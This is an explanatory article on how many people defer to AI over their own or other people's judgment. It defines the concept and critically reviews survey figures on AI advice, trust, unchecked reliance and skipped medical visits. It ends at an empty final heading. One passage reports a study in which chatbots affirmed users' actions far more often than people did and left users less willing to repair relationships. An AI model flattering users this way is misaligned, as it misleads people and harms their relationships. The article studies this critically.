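# How many people defer to AI over their own or other people's judgment

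## What counts as authority displacement?

Authority displacement occurs when a person lets an AI system's judgment replace their own, or that of someone they would otherwise have listened to. For example, a woman who wants to accept a job offer describes it to a chatbot, which advises against it, and she turns the job down without considering whether its objections were sound. It also occurs when a doctor prescribes a medicine, a chatbot disagrees, and the patient leaves the prescription unfilled on the chatbot's word.

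No study found so far measures how many people defer to AI in this way, in any country, profession or group of users. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) looked at the evidence on a closely related behaviour and judged it insufficient to say how common that behaviour is. Most of the studies they cite examined intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and did not observe what people did with the advice.

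Authority displacement is hard to count partly because it does not yet have a case definition. Epidemiologists begin a count with this kind of written rule, which they use to decide whether a person or an event qualifies.

### Where the term comes from

The term "authority displacement" comes from *Classifying Epistemic Relationships in Human-AI Interaction* (Yang and Ma, 2025), which draws on interviews with 31 academics about their use of AI in research and teaching. Yang and Ma sorted the responses into five "epistemic relationships", or ways a person and an AI system can relate to each other as sources of knowledge: Epistemic Abstention, Instrumental Reliance, Contingent Delegation, Co-agency Collaboration and Authority Displacement.

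*Towards a typology of epistemic relationships in human–AI interaction* (Yang and Ma), the version published in March 2026, sets out the coding scheme, which has five dimensions. Three concern knowledge: how the person assesses the AI's output, what type of trust they place in it, and what standing they keep as a knower. The other two are the activity and the metaphors that interviewees used for the AI.

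An imagined historian can illustrate the labels (the examples are not Yang and Ma's). If she keeps AI out of her scholarship, she abstains. If she has it tidy her footnotes, she relies on it as an instrument. If she lets it screen 400 abstracts on the condition that she can check the ones it rejects, that is contingent delegation. If she develops an argument with it over several drafts, that is collaboration. In all four cases, she still decides what is true about her period. Authority displacement begins when she believes a document is a forgery, the AI's output treats it as genuine, and she drops her view because the contrary answer came from an AI.

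*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) places abstention and authority displacement at opposite ends of a range of five types and warns against treating them as one phenomenon. The warning also applies to measuring "deference to AI" with a single number, because a survey question that combined minor and serious cases would mostly count the minor ones.

An interview study of this kind can show that a pattern exists and describe it, but it cannot establish how common the pattern is. Thirty-one people are too few. If they had been a random draw from all academics and three had shown authority displacement, the 95% confidence interval, the usual range of population values compatible with such a sample, would still run from about 2% to 26%. Academics are also an unusual group, since judging claims is their job. And the types are not fixed traits. Yang and Ma describe the roles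 as "dynamic and context-dependent", so the same historian could be a collaborator one day and a deferrer the next, and a count of historians would need a rule for classifying such cases.

### Reliance, trust and other neighbours

Several better-known concepts overlap with authority displacement, and researchers have measured most of them more often.

Reliance is the broadest term. It means using an AI's output in a task or decision, whether or not one checks it. A student who pastes a chatbot's summary into her notes relies on it even if she then verifies every line. In the *Rel-A.I* (2024) experiment, participants saw a question, such as the capital of Estonia, and the opening of an AI's reply, worded with more or less confidence. They scored points only by relying on the AI when it was right. The experimenters chose to study reliance rather than trust because reliance can be observed in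 what people do, while trust involves states of mind that vary. Someone can trust a chatbot's medical knowledge and never ask it anything. Milella and Cabitza (2026) surveyed 610 people and measured trust in automation separately from the propensity to defer to AI. The two scores correlated, so trust gives some indication of deference, but it is a poor substitute for measuring deference directly.

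People can rely on an AI's answer without checking it and still not be deferring to it. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see a Google AI Overview, the generated summary in search results, click the link to check it against the source. They take this as a sign that people treat the text as an authority. They may be right, but someone who looks up a museum's opening hours has no opinion about them to give up, and the click rate does not distinguish that person from someone who had good reason to doubt the summary.

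Cognitive offloading means shifting mental work onto a tool, as a shopping list does for memory. Lack and colleagues use "cognitive deference" to mean almost the same thing, though they note that with AI the work can now include judgment itself. *Position* (2026), a position paper on AI as an extension of the mind, finds it more worrying when people offload source monitoring, which is keeping track of where a claim came from and how far to believe it. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) similarly separates delegating an inquiry from offloading a belief. A person who tells an AI "research this; I'll decide" keeps the final say over what to believe, while one who simply accepts its recommendation of a shop has offloaded the belief.

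Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and discount information that contradicts it. For example, a pharmacist might ignore a warning printed on a box because her software raised no alarm. She may do this without thinking the software knows better than she does, simply because she is busy or used to it being right. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore distinguishes automation bias from misplaced authority, where users wrongly believe a system is an expert.

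Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny and overriding one's own intuition and deliberation. An example is a test-taker who has the right hunch about a puzzle but enters the chatbot's wrong answer. The concept is close to authority displacement, but it covers only overriding one's own thinking, not ignoring another person's advice, such as a doctor's, in favor of AI.

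Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno define AI delegation as using an AI's recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision with limited independent verification, limited comparison with alternatives, or reduced deliberation. Moving one's savings into the allocation a chatbot proposes, without looking at any other, would qualify, but asking it how pensions work normally would not. Their definition is wider than authority displacement in one respect, because it does not require that anyone held a different view beforehand. It is also narrower, because it requires a consequential decision, and a person can drop a belief about history or politics because a chatbot disagrees without deciding anything.

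### Whose judgment gives way

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno list sources of advice that a person might once have consulted and now skips: a physician about symptoms, a lawyer about a contract, a financial adviser, a trusted friend, or "their own conscience". Showing that AI replaced a person's own judgment requires evidence of what they thought beforehand. If it replaced someone else's, the evidence has to include what that other person advised, or would have advised, and whether anyone would have asked them.

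Deferring to AI over other people's judgment takes two forms. A patient may hear a doctor's advice and then follow the AI's instead, which leaves some trace. Or he may consult the AI and never see the doctor, so nobody knows what advice he would have received. Skipped consultations are probably harder to count, because the researcher has to establish that the patient would otherwise have sought one.

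Losing a doctor's judgment also has different consequences from losing one's own hunch. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that delegation to a professional is partial, can be contested, and carries liability if things go wrong. AI systems do not always encourage people to go without professional advice. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) had simulated users challenge the answers of 14 models. The models pointed to an outside expert or source in 57% of their replies on health advice and 49% on legal advice. These exchanges were scripted, and users who never object may see fewer such referrals.

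### When deference is reasonable

People often defer to others, and they are usually right to. Lack and colleagues give the example of patients, who trust clinicians because training and experience put clinicians in a better position to recommend treatment. Philosophers call someone in that position an epistemic authority. Lack and colleagues follow the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who holds that people may presume someone else has this authority if they reasonably judge that the other person will reach a more accurate conclusion than they could alone.

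Philosophers disagree about what a person should do with an authority's opinion, and Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the debate to AI. One position, which he calls AI preemptionism, holds that the output of a recognised and reliable system should replace the user's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them.

The argument for always deferring to a more accurate system rests on track records. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, a person manages 70%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34% of questions, and the system will be right in about four-fifths of those. If the person sides with herself in a random half of the disagreements, her accuracy will be 80%, compared with 90% if she always defers. Siding with herself at all lowers her accuracy unless she can tell when she is likely to be right.

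Lange objects that sometimes she can tell. A layperson may know a relevant fact that the system never had. The system's track record may lead her to assume that it has considered everything, and its opacity makes that assumption hard to test. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis has no grounds for her conclusion, so she has less to go on when the next case looks odd. Lange therefore prefers a "total evidence" view, on which the AI's output is one reason among others, though often a heavy one. The user defers by default, but withholds or revisits that deference if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, the system shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

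The two opening examples differ on this account. The woman with the job offer probably knows things about her own ambitions that she didn't tell the chatbot, so she has grounds to hold back from deferring to it. The patient's doctor disagrees with the chatbot, and if the doctor is at least as reliable on the matter, that disagreement alone is enough to suspend deference. Following a chatbot over a competent professional is therefore harder to justify than following it over one's own lay guess.

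Lange thinks few current AI systems qualify as authorities, and he names narrowly focused, clinically validated medical imaging tools among those that come close. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine go further in *Experts or Authorities?*, denying that an AI system can have genuine epistemic expertise, because expertise requires a relation to understanding that such systems lack. But Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that AI advice can improve poor decisions and reach people who cannot afford a professional. Researchers can count cases of authority displacement without settling these questions, as long as nobody reads the total as a count of mistakes.

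Lange's distinction is hard to measure. When none of his four circumstances applies, the preemptionist and the person who weighs the total evidence both end up with the AI's answer. An observer who records only that someone followed the advice cannot tell them apart. The observer can distinguish them when something is wrong with the advice, or when there is some evidence of how the person reached the answer.

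### A working case definition

The definition below is this reference's own, and none of the studies discussed here has adopted it. An event counts as authority displacement if:

1. a rival judgment existed or was readily available, either the person's own or that of someone they would otherwise have listened to;
2. the AI's view replaced that judgment in what the person went on to believe or do; and
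3. the person did not weigh the reasons on either side.

The requirement about weighing excludes persuasion. If the woman reads the chatbot's warning that the company's share options are worth little, checks the terms and changes her mind, she has learned something, so the event does not count. The definition works for some difficult cases but needs refining for others.

**A calculator.** A diner guesses that the bill comes to 80, the calculator shows 94.50, and he accepts it at once. This meets all three conditions if they are read literally. Including it still seems wrong because, as Lack and colleagues explain, calculators, maps and clocks have no expertise, judgment or responsibility, and people trust them for their design and calibration. (Later in the paper they write that people do grant a calculator epistemic authority for sums, so the line is not firm.) The definition therefore covers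 only AI systems and questions that call for judgment.

A driver using a satnav in a strange town has no route of her own to give up. On her daily commute, though, she may abandon her favourite route because the satnav shows another. That comes close to authority displacement, but including it in a survey would produce very high numbers that mostly reflect trivial decisions. The definition therefore excludes navigation and covers only chatbots and similar advisers. Even for those, a count should report trivial and serious matters separately.

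A user who asks a chatbot to play his master and writes to it with elaborate obedience is not displacing authority, because he has not handed over any judgment about his actual life. It would count if he then abandoned a real-life decision because the character told him to. This distinction matters for studies that work from text alone, such as the Anthropic-led study of conversations with Claude, which coded "authority projection" where users treated the AI as a superior or definitive guide.

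A person who knows nothing about fuses asks an AI which one to buy and buys it. He had no judgment of his own to displace, and Lange grants that full deference is most compelling when a layperson has no prior beliefs to draw on. Whether this counts as authority displacement therefore depends on whether another person's judgment was "readily available". Almost everyone with a phone could find some human opinion on fuses, so a loose reading of that phrase would count nearly every question anyone asks. The definition uses a strict reading, which counts the novice only if he would otherwise have asked a particular person, such as a shop assistant.

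**A user flattered into keeping an opinion.** Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford University tested 11 leading AI systems and found that the systems affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, according to an Associated Press report on their March 2026 study in *Science* (O'Brien, 2026, *AI is so sycophantic there’s a Reddit channel called ‘AITA’*). In experiments, about 2,400 participants discussed personal conflicts with a chatbot, and those who got the over-affirming version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Making the chatbot's tone more neutral without changing the content made no difference.

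A participant who already believed she was right, and believes it more firmly after talking to the chatbot, has been influenced, but her judgment has not been replaced. This influence may well do more damage than many cases that meet the definition. If another participant was about to accept her partner's complaint, and changed her mind because the chatbot took her side, the AI's view displaced her partner's. Telling these two cases apart requires knowing what each participant believed before the conversation.

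### From cases to prevalence

Prevalence is the share of a defined population that meets a defined criterion within a stated period. The numerator is the number of cases, and the denominator is the number of people or things that could have been cases. The choice of which unit to count can change the result more than refining the definition of a case.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 adults make 20,000 decisions of some importance in a month. Of them, 600 use a chatbot and together have 6,000 conversations with it. Sixty of those conversations end in authority displacement, each over a different decision.

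| Unit | Cases | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 60 | 20,000 | 0.3% |
| Conversations | 60 | 6,000 | 1% |
| All adults, if 20 people account for every case | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Chatbot users, if 20 people account for every case | 20 | 600 | 3.3% |
| All adults, if each case involves a different person | 60 | 1,000 | 6% |

All five percentages describe the same month. The percentage of conversations doesn't show how many people were involved. Reading "1% of conversations" as "1% of people" would be wrong by a factor of two or six, depending on how concentrated the cases are.

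The period matters as much. Prevalence over a year stays at 2% if the same 20 adults account for the cases every month, but reaches 24% if a different 20 do so each month. A figure for people also needs a threshold, because "people who defer to AI" sounds like it describes a settled habit rather than one lapse in a year. Since Yang and Ma found that the same person's role shifts with the context, it is safer to report the share of people who did it at least once in the period.

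## What do national surveys say about reliance on AI's judgment?

Pollsters in many countries have asked people whether they use AI, what they use it for and how far they trust it. No national survey found so far asked whether people had dropped a view of their own because an AI disagreed. The list below arranges the possible questions by how close they come to authority displacement, starting with the most distant. The person:

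1. has used AI;
2. has asked it for advice;
3. trusts the advice;
4. acts on it without checking;
5. would let it decide;
6. has followed it against their own view.

We can't work out the figure for one of these steps from the figure for the step before it. For example, someone may tell a pollster that he hardly trusts chatbots and still follow a chatbot's advice about a rash that evening because the doctor's surgery is closed.

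### Using AI and asking it for advice

Surveys disagree even about how many people have used AI. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University pollsters phoned 1,397 randomly selected US adults, and 27% said they had never used it, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. A month later, a publicity firm put similar questions to 2,127 US adults on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Clear Spark Digital's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026) reports that only 2.4% had never used an AI tool to find information. Slightly different wording cannot explain a gap that large, but people who fill in questionnaires on a website are more used to the internet than people a pollster reaches by dialling random numbers.

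For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute surveyed 2,002 UK adults through Prolific in December 2025. They found that 92.7% had used a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They cite lower figures from two other surveys, 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC and 40% in a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Their sample matched the population on age, gender and region, but they warn that its rates of use probably don't represent the UK as a whole. They think it is better evidence of what users do with chatbots.

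Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found in 2026 that the most common uses of AI were work, study and general information-seeking, as Enock and Margetts note. Most people counted as AI users in a survey are therefore drafting emails and looking things up.

Ipsos' *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice* reports an online survey of 2,189 people aged 16 to 75 in Great Britain in July 2025. It found that 18% had used AI for advice on personal problems, 7% had asked it for guidance on romance, and 9% had used it as a substitute for a therapist or counsellor. The 9% figure comes closest to measuring how many people replaced another person's judgment with AI's, but it would also include people who replaced nobody because they could never have afforded a therapist and had no one else to consult.

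In the United States, 20% of Quinnipiac's respondents said they sought medical advice from AI. Gallup surveyed 5,075 adults aged 21 and over in spring 2026, and about one in five of those who had looked for financial advice in the past year had turned to AI, according to the Korea Times' *Some use AI for financial guidance but few trust it* (2026). Quinnipiac's figure is a share of all adults, while Gallup's covers only those who sought financial advice.

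How many people consult AI also depends heavily on the subject. When the Pew Research Center asked 3,560 US adults in December 2025 where they first turn for more information about breaking news, 1% named AI chatbots, according to Mediaite's *Overhyped?*. Another 28% named search engines, where Pew noted they may see AI-generated summaries, so some may be reading an AI's account of the news without counting themselves as AI users.

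### From a share of users to a share of adults

Enock and Margetts asked regular users (those who used a chatbot at least weekly) about five kinds of use. The figures below combine "very often" and "occasionally" answers.

| Use | Share of weekly users |
|---|---|
| Practical tasks, such as writing text or looking up facts | 91% |
| Collaboration and planning | 75% |
| Personal and emotional support | 31% |
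| Deep and meaningful conversation | 25% |
| Role-play with AI characters | 14% |

The survey's examples of personal support were talking through relationship problems and asking for help with important decisions. The 31% covers both, but only the second involves a judgment that someone might hand over to a chatbot. Women were more likely than men to use chatbots for personal support, and younger people were more likely than older people.

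It would be easy to repeat the result as "31% of British adults turn to AI for personal support". To turn a share of users into a share of adults, one multiplies it by the share of adults who are users. In this sample 68% used a chatbot weekly, so the 31% amounts to about 21% of respondents. But the BBC study found that only 35% of the UK public did so, and with that figure the result is:

0.31 × 0.35 = 0.11, or about 11% of adults.

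This estimate assumes that weekly users on Prolific behave like weekly users elsewhere, and it leaves out anyone who uses chatbots less than once a week. If all of the 58% who had ever used one sought personal support at the same rate, the figure would be 18%, but occasional users are probably less likely to seek it. Ipsos also found 18%, with a question that counted anyone who had ever asked for personal advice, so the two surveys are roughly compatible when their results are expressed as shares of the same population.

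The institute announced the survey under the headline *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026), but a single round of questions cannot show an increase. Enock and Margetts describe their results as a baseline for measuring later change.

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 Elon University poll of US adults, 65% of whom had used an LLM in the past week. Of the users, 39% said they were growing overly dependent on LLMs for answers rather than thinking for themselves. If "users" means that 65%, about 25% of all adults said this. The question comes closer than most survey questions to asking whether people give up their own judgment, but people may misjudge their own dependence. Someone could also answer yes because they worry about using LLMs too often for simple lookups, such as recipes.

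### Trusting the advice

Enock and Margetts also asked about trust, this time including people who had never used a chatbot. Each respondent rated information on two topics drawn at random from six, so about 670 people rated each topic. The share who trusted chatbots at least somewhat was 71% for public services, 70% for climate change, 69% for legal matters, 67% for health, 63% for elections and 38% for personal relationships.

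Quinnipiac's respondents appeared far more sceptical. Only 21% said they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, while 76% said only some of the time or hardly ever. The different samples account for part of the gap, but the answer options probably matter as much. A person who trusts a chatbot "somewhat" may still check everything important. Counting only the people in the Oxford survey who trusted chatbots "very much" lowers the figure for health from 67% to 18%. Similarly, about three in ten adults in Gallup's survey had "a great deal" or "some" confidence in AI's expertise on money, but just 3% had "a great deal".

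Trust in AI and use of it also vary separately. In the Oxford survey, older people used chatbots less for every purpose, yet they were somewhat more likely to trust them on elections, legal matters and health after adjusting for regular use and other characteristics. In the United States, the share of Quinnipiac's respondents who use AI for research rose from 37% to 51% in about a year, while trust hardly changed.

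### Acting without checking, and the 66% figure

The common claim that 66% of people rely on AI without checking it comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG. Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, 48,340 people in 47 countries completed its online questionnaire. One part, on AI at work, covered more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*.

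Among employees who used AI at work, 34% said they had never "relied on AI output without evaluating the information", 24% said they rarely had, and 42% said they had done so sometimes, often or very often. The 66% figure combines the last two groups, so it includes people who had done this only once.

The study's own summary began to broaden the finding by referring to two in three "employees" without repeating that they were employees who use AI. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, an article in a Rwandan newspaper, reports the finding as "Many rely on AI output without evaluating accuracy (66%)". The same list also gives 66% as the share of people who use AI regularly, which makes the two figures easier to confuse. Ahmed, in *How AI Shapes User Perceptions of Authority*, a post on the blog of a company that sells AI search monitoring, writes that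 66% of "people" rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. He opens the post with what appears to be the same figure, worded as "66% of users defer without verification".

The original finding was about employees who use AI and had left an answer unevaluated at least once. By then, it had become a claim that people in general habitually defer to AI's answers.

The base can be calculated from two other figures in the study. About 67% of respondents had jobs, and 27% of employees never used AI at work, so 73% did.

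| Who | Relied on AI at work without evaluating it, ever | Sometimes or more often |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who use AI at work | 66% | 42% |
| All employees | 48% | 31% |
| All adults surveyed | 32% | 21% |

The bottom row covers only work, so it doesn't estimate unchecked reliance in life as a whole. Asked a similar question about their studies, 76% of students who used AI said they had relied on it without evaluating the output. People also use chatbots at home, but the survey didn't ask this question about home use. The row does show that "66% of people" is about twice what the survey supports for unchecked reliance at work.

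Most of the 66% who had skipped a check at least once must check at other times. The same study asked employees about five kinds of critical engagement, such as verifying the accuracy of output before using it, and for each kind, only 4% to 7% said they never did it. The questions also probably don't separate people who check from people who defer, since employees with AI training were more likely than others to report both complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%) and critical engagement most of the time (53% against 40%).

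Only the survey by Clear Spark Digital links unchecked answers to actual decisions. The share who had made a real-life decision based on information from an AI tool and rarely or never verified what it told them was about 9%. In the survey's headline figures, 78.5% of respondents had made such a decision and only 17.4% of users always verified the answers. These figures don't mean that some 60% of Americans act on unchecked answers, because most people who don't always verify do so some of the time.

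Nine percent of a sample in which nearly everyone uses AI would be about 7% of a population in which 73% do. This is a rough estimate from one survey, by a firm that sells services that depend on people noticing its research. "Verify" is also a loose term, since 41% of AI users in the survey said they checked answers by asking the same tool follow-up questions, so they still relied on the system they were checking.

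### Letting AI decide

When asked in principle, few people want AI to have the final say. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two waves. Respondents in both waves rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of the same seven decisions: spotting fake news on a social network, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, making a medical diagnosis, choosing a job applicant for interview, stopping a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner. They then picked the best way of making each decision, and the table gives the average across all seven.

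| Best way to decide | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, and a human checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human decides, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| Humans alone | 18.0% | 25.5% |

The fall in support for letting AI decide alone is small enough to be due to chance. The clearest changes were that fewer people wanted AI to decide under supervision and more wanted it kept out altogether. The share of answers calling an AI decision "not acceptable at all" also rose, from 24% to 30%. Support depended heavily on the stakes, and only about 3% would let AI decide without human oversight whether to stop a therapy.

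The timing fits the idea that ChatGPT and the publicity around it made people warier, but two surveys 17 months apart aren't enough to rule out other causes. Gillespie and colleagues found a similar change when they compared 17 countries in late 2022 and late 2024. People's willingness to rely on AI had fallen in most of the countries, even though the share of employees using AI at work had risen from 54% to 67%.

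The Swiss survey also measures authority displacement less directly than its subject suggests. All seven decisions in the survey are ones that a bank, a hospital or a prison service would make, so respondents who accept an AI decision give up an official's judgment rather than their own. The questionnaire's introduction defined AI with examples such as Alexa, self-driving cars and facial recognition, and fewer than half of the second group had ever tried ChatGPT. The most popular answer was a human who decides with advice from AI, but a doctor in that arrangement could still follow every recommendation without thinking about it.

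Other surveys also found that few people want AI to decide alone. When Gillespie and colleagues asked employees about the best mix of human and AI involvement in managers' decisions, 2% chose AI alone and 10% chose a mix that was three-quarters AI. Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) reports that 81% of people preferred a combination of AI and humans to AI alone for reading medical scans, even after Quinnipiac's pollsters told them that AI might read scans better than humans.

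Respondents are more enthusiastic when asked about personal tasks. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz et al., 2026) showed 289 US adults one task from each of nine areas of life and asked how much of each task they would want an AI to do if the AI could do all of it. Of the 2,601 answers, 15% were "the entire amount" and 16% were "none". Respondents chose "the entire amount" for 25% of communication tasks, 17% of personal finance tasks and 10% of mental health and emotional support tasks.

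These respondents were unusually familiar with AI. Wheeler and colleagues recruited them through their own contacts and Prolific, and accepted only people who had used AI before. About 54% used LLMs at least daily, and 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI, so the results don't represent the American public. The 15% figure is also a share of answers, so it doesn't mean that 15% of these respondents would leave everything to AI.

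Letting an AI do a task is also different from letting it make the decisions. One respondent wanted the AI to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Someone who has an AI book travel on those terms still decides what to book.

### Which steps have no data

The table below puts the main results in order. Words in quotation marks come from the questionnaires, and the other questions are paraphrased.

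| Step | Survey | Country and date | Sample | Question | Base | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has used AI | Quinnipiac, in The Decoder | US, March 2026 | 1,397 adults, by phone | Ever used AI tools | All adults | 73% |
| Has asked for advice | Ipsos | Great Britain, July 2025 | 2,189 people aged 16–75, online | Used AI for advice on personal problems | Everyone surveyed | 18% |
| | Quinnipiac, in The Decoder | US, March 2026 | 1,397 adults, by phone | Uses AI for medical advice | All adults | 20% |
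| | Gallup, in the Korea Times | US, spring 2026 | 5,075 adults aged 21 and over | Turned to AI for financial advice in the past year | People who sought financial advice | About 20% |
| | Enock and Margetts | UK, December 2025 | 2,002 adults, Prolific | Uses chatbots "for personal and emotional support" | Weekly users | 31% |
| Trusts the advice | Enock and Margetts | UK, December 2025 | About 670 of the 2,002 | Trusts chatbots' information on health | Everyone given that topic | 67% at least somewhat, 18% very much |
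| | Quinnipiac, in The Decoder | US, March 2026 | 1,397 adults, by phone | How often AI-generated information can be trusted | All adults | 21% most or almost all of the time |
| Acts without checking | Gillespie and colleagues | 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | 48,340 adults, online | "Relied on AI output without evaluating the information" | Employees who use AI at work | 66% ever, 42% sometimes or more |
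| | Clear Spark Digital | US, April 2026 | 2,127 adults, Prolific | Has made a decision based on AI, and rarely or never verifies | Everyone surveyed | About 9% |
| Would let it decide | Baumann and colleagues | Switzerland, July to August 2023 | 1,488 adults | "The optimal way to make the following decisions" | All adults | 6.7% AI alone |
| | Wheeler and colleagues | US, April to July 2026 | 289 people with AI experience | "How much of the task would you want it to do?" | Answers, nine per person | 15% the entire amount |
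| Has followed it against their own view | None found | | | | | |

Only the last row describes authority displacement, and it is empty. The nearest result comes from a 2025 Human Clarity Institute survey, which Ahmed cites. In it, 44% of respondents said they doubt their own view more when AI disagrees with them. The survey had 201 respondents across six English-speaking countries, so even a perfectly random sample would have had a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. Respondents who doubt their view may still keep it, or may sensibly look the matter up before deciding.

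Two other rows are only partly filled. No survey here asked a random sample of the general public how often they act on a chatbot's answer outside work without checking it. None asked a nationally representative sample whether they would let a chatbot make a personal decision for them, such as whether to leave a job or a partner.

Filling in the last row would take more than one question. A pollster would need to ask whether an AI had contradicted the respondent on something important in the past month, what the respondent had thought before, what they did next, and whether they had looked into the AI's reasons. The first question would be useful even alone, because nobody knows how often chatbots contradict their users on important matters, and people can't choose an AI's view over their own if it never contradicts them.

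## How often do people rank AI above other people?

An AI's judgment can also take the place of another person's. Suppose a man has a doctor's appointment because his knee has hurt for a week. If he asks a chatbot and then sees the doctor, he has consulted AI first. If the chatbot's answer leads him to cancel, he has consulted AI instead of the doctor. If the doctor tells him to rest but he goes running because the chatbot recommended exercise, he has sided with AI against the doctor.

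Polls and headlines often confuse consulting AI before other people with consulting it instead of them. A patient who asks AI first and then sees a doctor still gets her opinion and can follow it, so AI hasn't replaced her. When he asks AI instead, it replaces the doctor only if he could have afforded to see her and would have done so.

### Asking AI first

Most of the reliable figures concern health. In late 2025, Gallup surveyed more than 5,500 US adults with West Health, a group of nonprofit health organisations (Raynes and Maese, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*). A quarter had used AI for health information or advice. Among those who had done so in the past 30 days, 59% had used it for research before seeing a doctor and 56% after seeing one.

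In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, 22% said they used chatbots to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis. The figure doesn't show how many of them got an answer that conflicted with the diagnosis, or what they did about it.

More US adults seek health advice from professionals and search engines than from AI. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) surveyed 1,343 US adults in February and March. In the past year, 80% had sought health information or advice from a professional, 68% from a search engine and 32% from AI. In *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026) also found that health care providers were the most common source, and the one Americans considered most accurate.

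The available numbers on whether people seek advice from AI or from friends and colleagues come mainly from Use.AI, which sells a single subscription to several language models (Mealha, 2026, *Over 50% of workers say AI makes them look more experienced*). The company gains if people believe that everyone is consulting AI. One of its press releases, Cooperative Agency's *People turn to AI instead of others for everyday advice*, reports a survey of about 6,800 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Europe and Latin America, in which 72% said they now ask AI before they ask a friend, colleague or family member. The "instead of" in the headline goes further than this finding, because some of the 72% may have gone on to ask a friend as well. Others may have had a question too small to bother anyone with.

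### Asking AI instead of a person

Gallup and West Health asked a better question about replacement in *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*: whether information or advice from AI had led respondents not to see a healthcare provider they "otherwise would have seen". Among people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 14% said yes.

This meets two conditions of the working definition of authority displacement, because respondents named a person they would have consulted and said AI's advice was why they didn't. Their answers don't show whether they weighed the reasons behind the advice. If someone reads that a cold usually clears up within ten days, compares the symptoms with her own and stays home, she has skipped a doctor's visit without deferring to anyone.

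The 14% is a share of recent users. As a share of all US adults, between 3.5% and 5.3% skipped a visit in a month because of an AI's advice, depending on which base is right. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026) reports that roughly 14 million people skipped a visit, which would require 100 million recent users. But it also reports that over 66 million have ever used AI for health, and 14% of that is only about 9 million. The base for the question may have been larger than the published 25% implies, because West Health-Gallup gives a sample size of 2,407 for it, or 43% of everyone surveyed.

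West Health also says that 84% of recent users still saw a provider. That is probably the share who answered "no" to the question about skipping a visit. A healthy person with no plans to see a doctor would also answer "no", so the figure doesn't measure how many people saw a provider.

Most people who skipped a visit did not strongly trust AI's health information. Only 4% of recent users strongly trusted its accuracy, so even if all of them skipped a visit, they would make up at most 4 in every 14 people who did. A survey that used strong trust to identify people who defer to AI would miss most of them.

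KFF's poll produces higher numbers with a looser question. Among people who had used AI for advice on their physical health in the past year, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Among those who had used it for mental health, 42% did. Multiplying the remainders by the share of adults in each group gives:

- physical health: 0.42 × 0.29 = 0.12, or about 12% of adults;
- mental health: 0.58 × 0.16 = 0.09, or about 9% of adults.

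These people asked an AI and didn't see a professional afterwards, but many may never have intended to, since a question like how much protein to eat doesn't require an appointment. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* notes that KFF didn't ask why people hadn't followed up, and that many users, especially young ones, gave cost and access as major reasons for turning to AI.

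In KFF's poll, 19% of people who used AI for health said a major reason was that they couldn't afford to see a provider, and 18% said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% cited the lack of a provider or appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. People without a doctor seem to turn to other free sources too. In a later KFF poll, a similar share of people who got health information from social media, 17%, gave lack of a regular provider or cost as a major reason.

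In the West Health survey, 27% of recent users said they had turned to AI because they didn't want to pay for a visit, and 14% because they couldn't. Respondents could give several reasons, so the percentages overlap. The share who couldn't pay was 32% in households with incomes under $24,000 and 2% in those with $180,000 or more. Someone who could have paid for a doctor but chose a free chatbot has passed over the doctor's judgment, though perhaps only because of the price.

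KFF also found that 18% of people who had used AI for health said a major reason was that they felt its information was as reliable as what a provider would tell them. That is about 6% of all adults, and they put AI level with a health professional rather than above one.

### Siding with AI against a person

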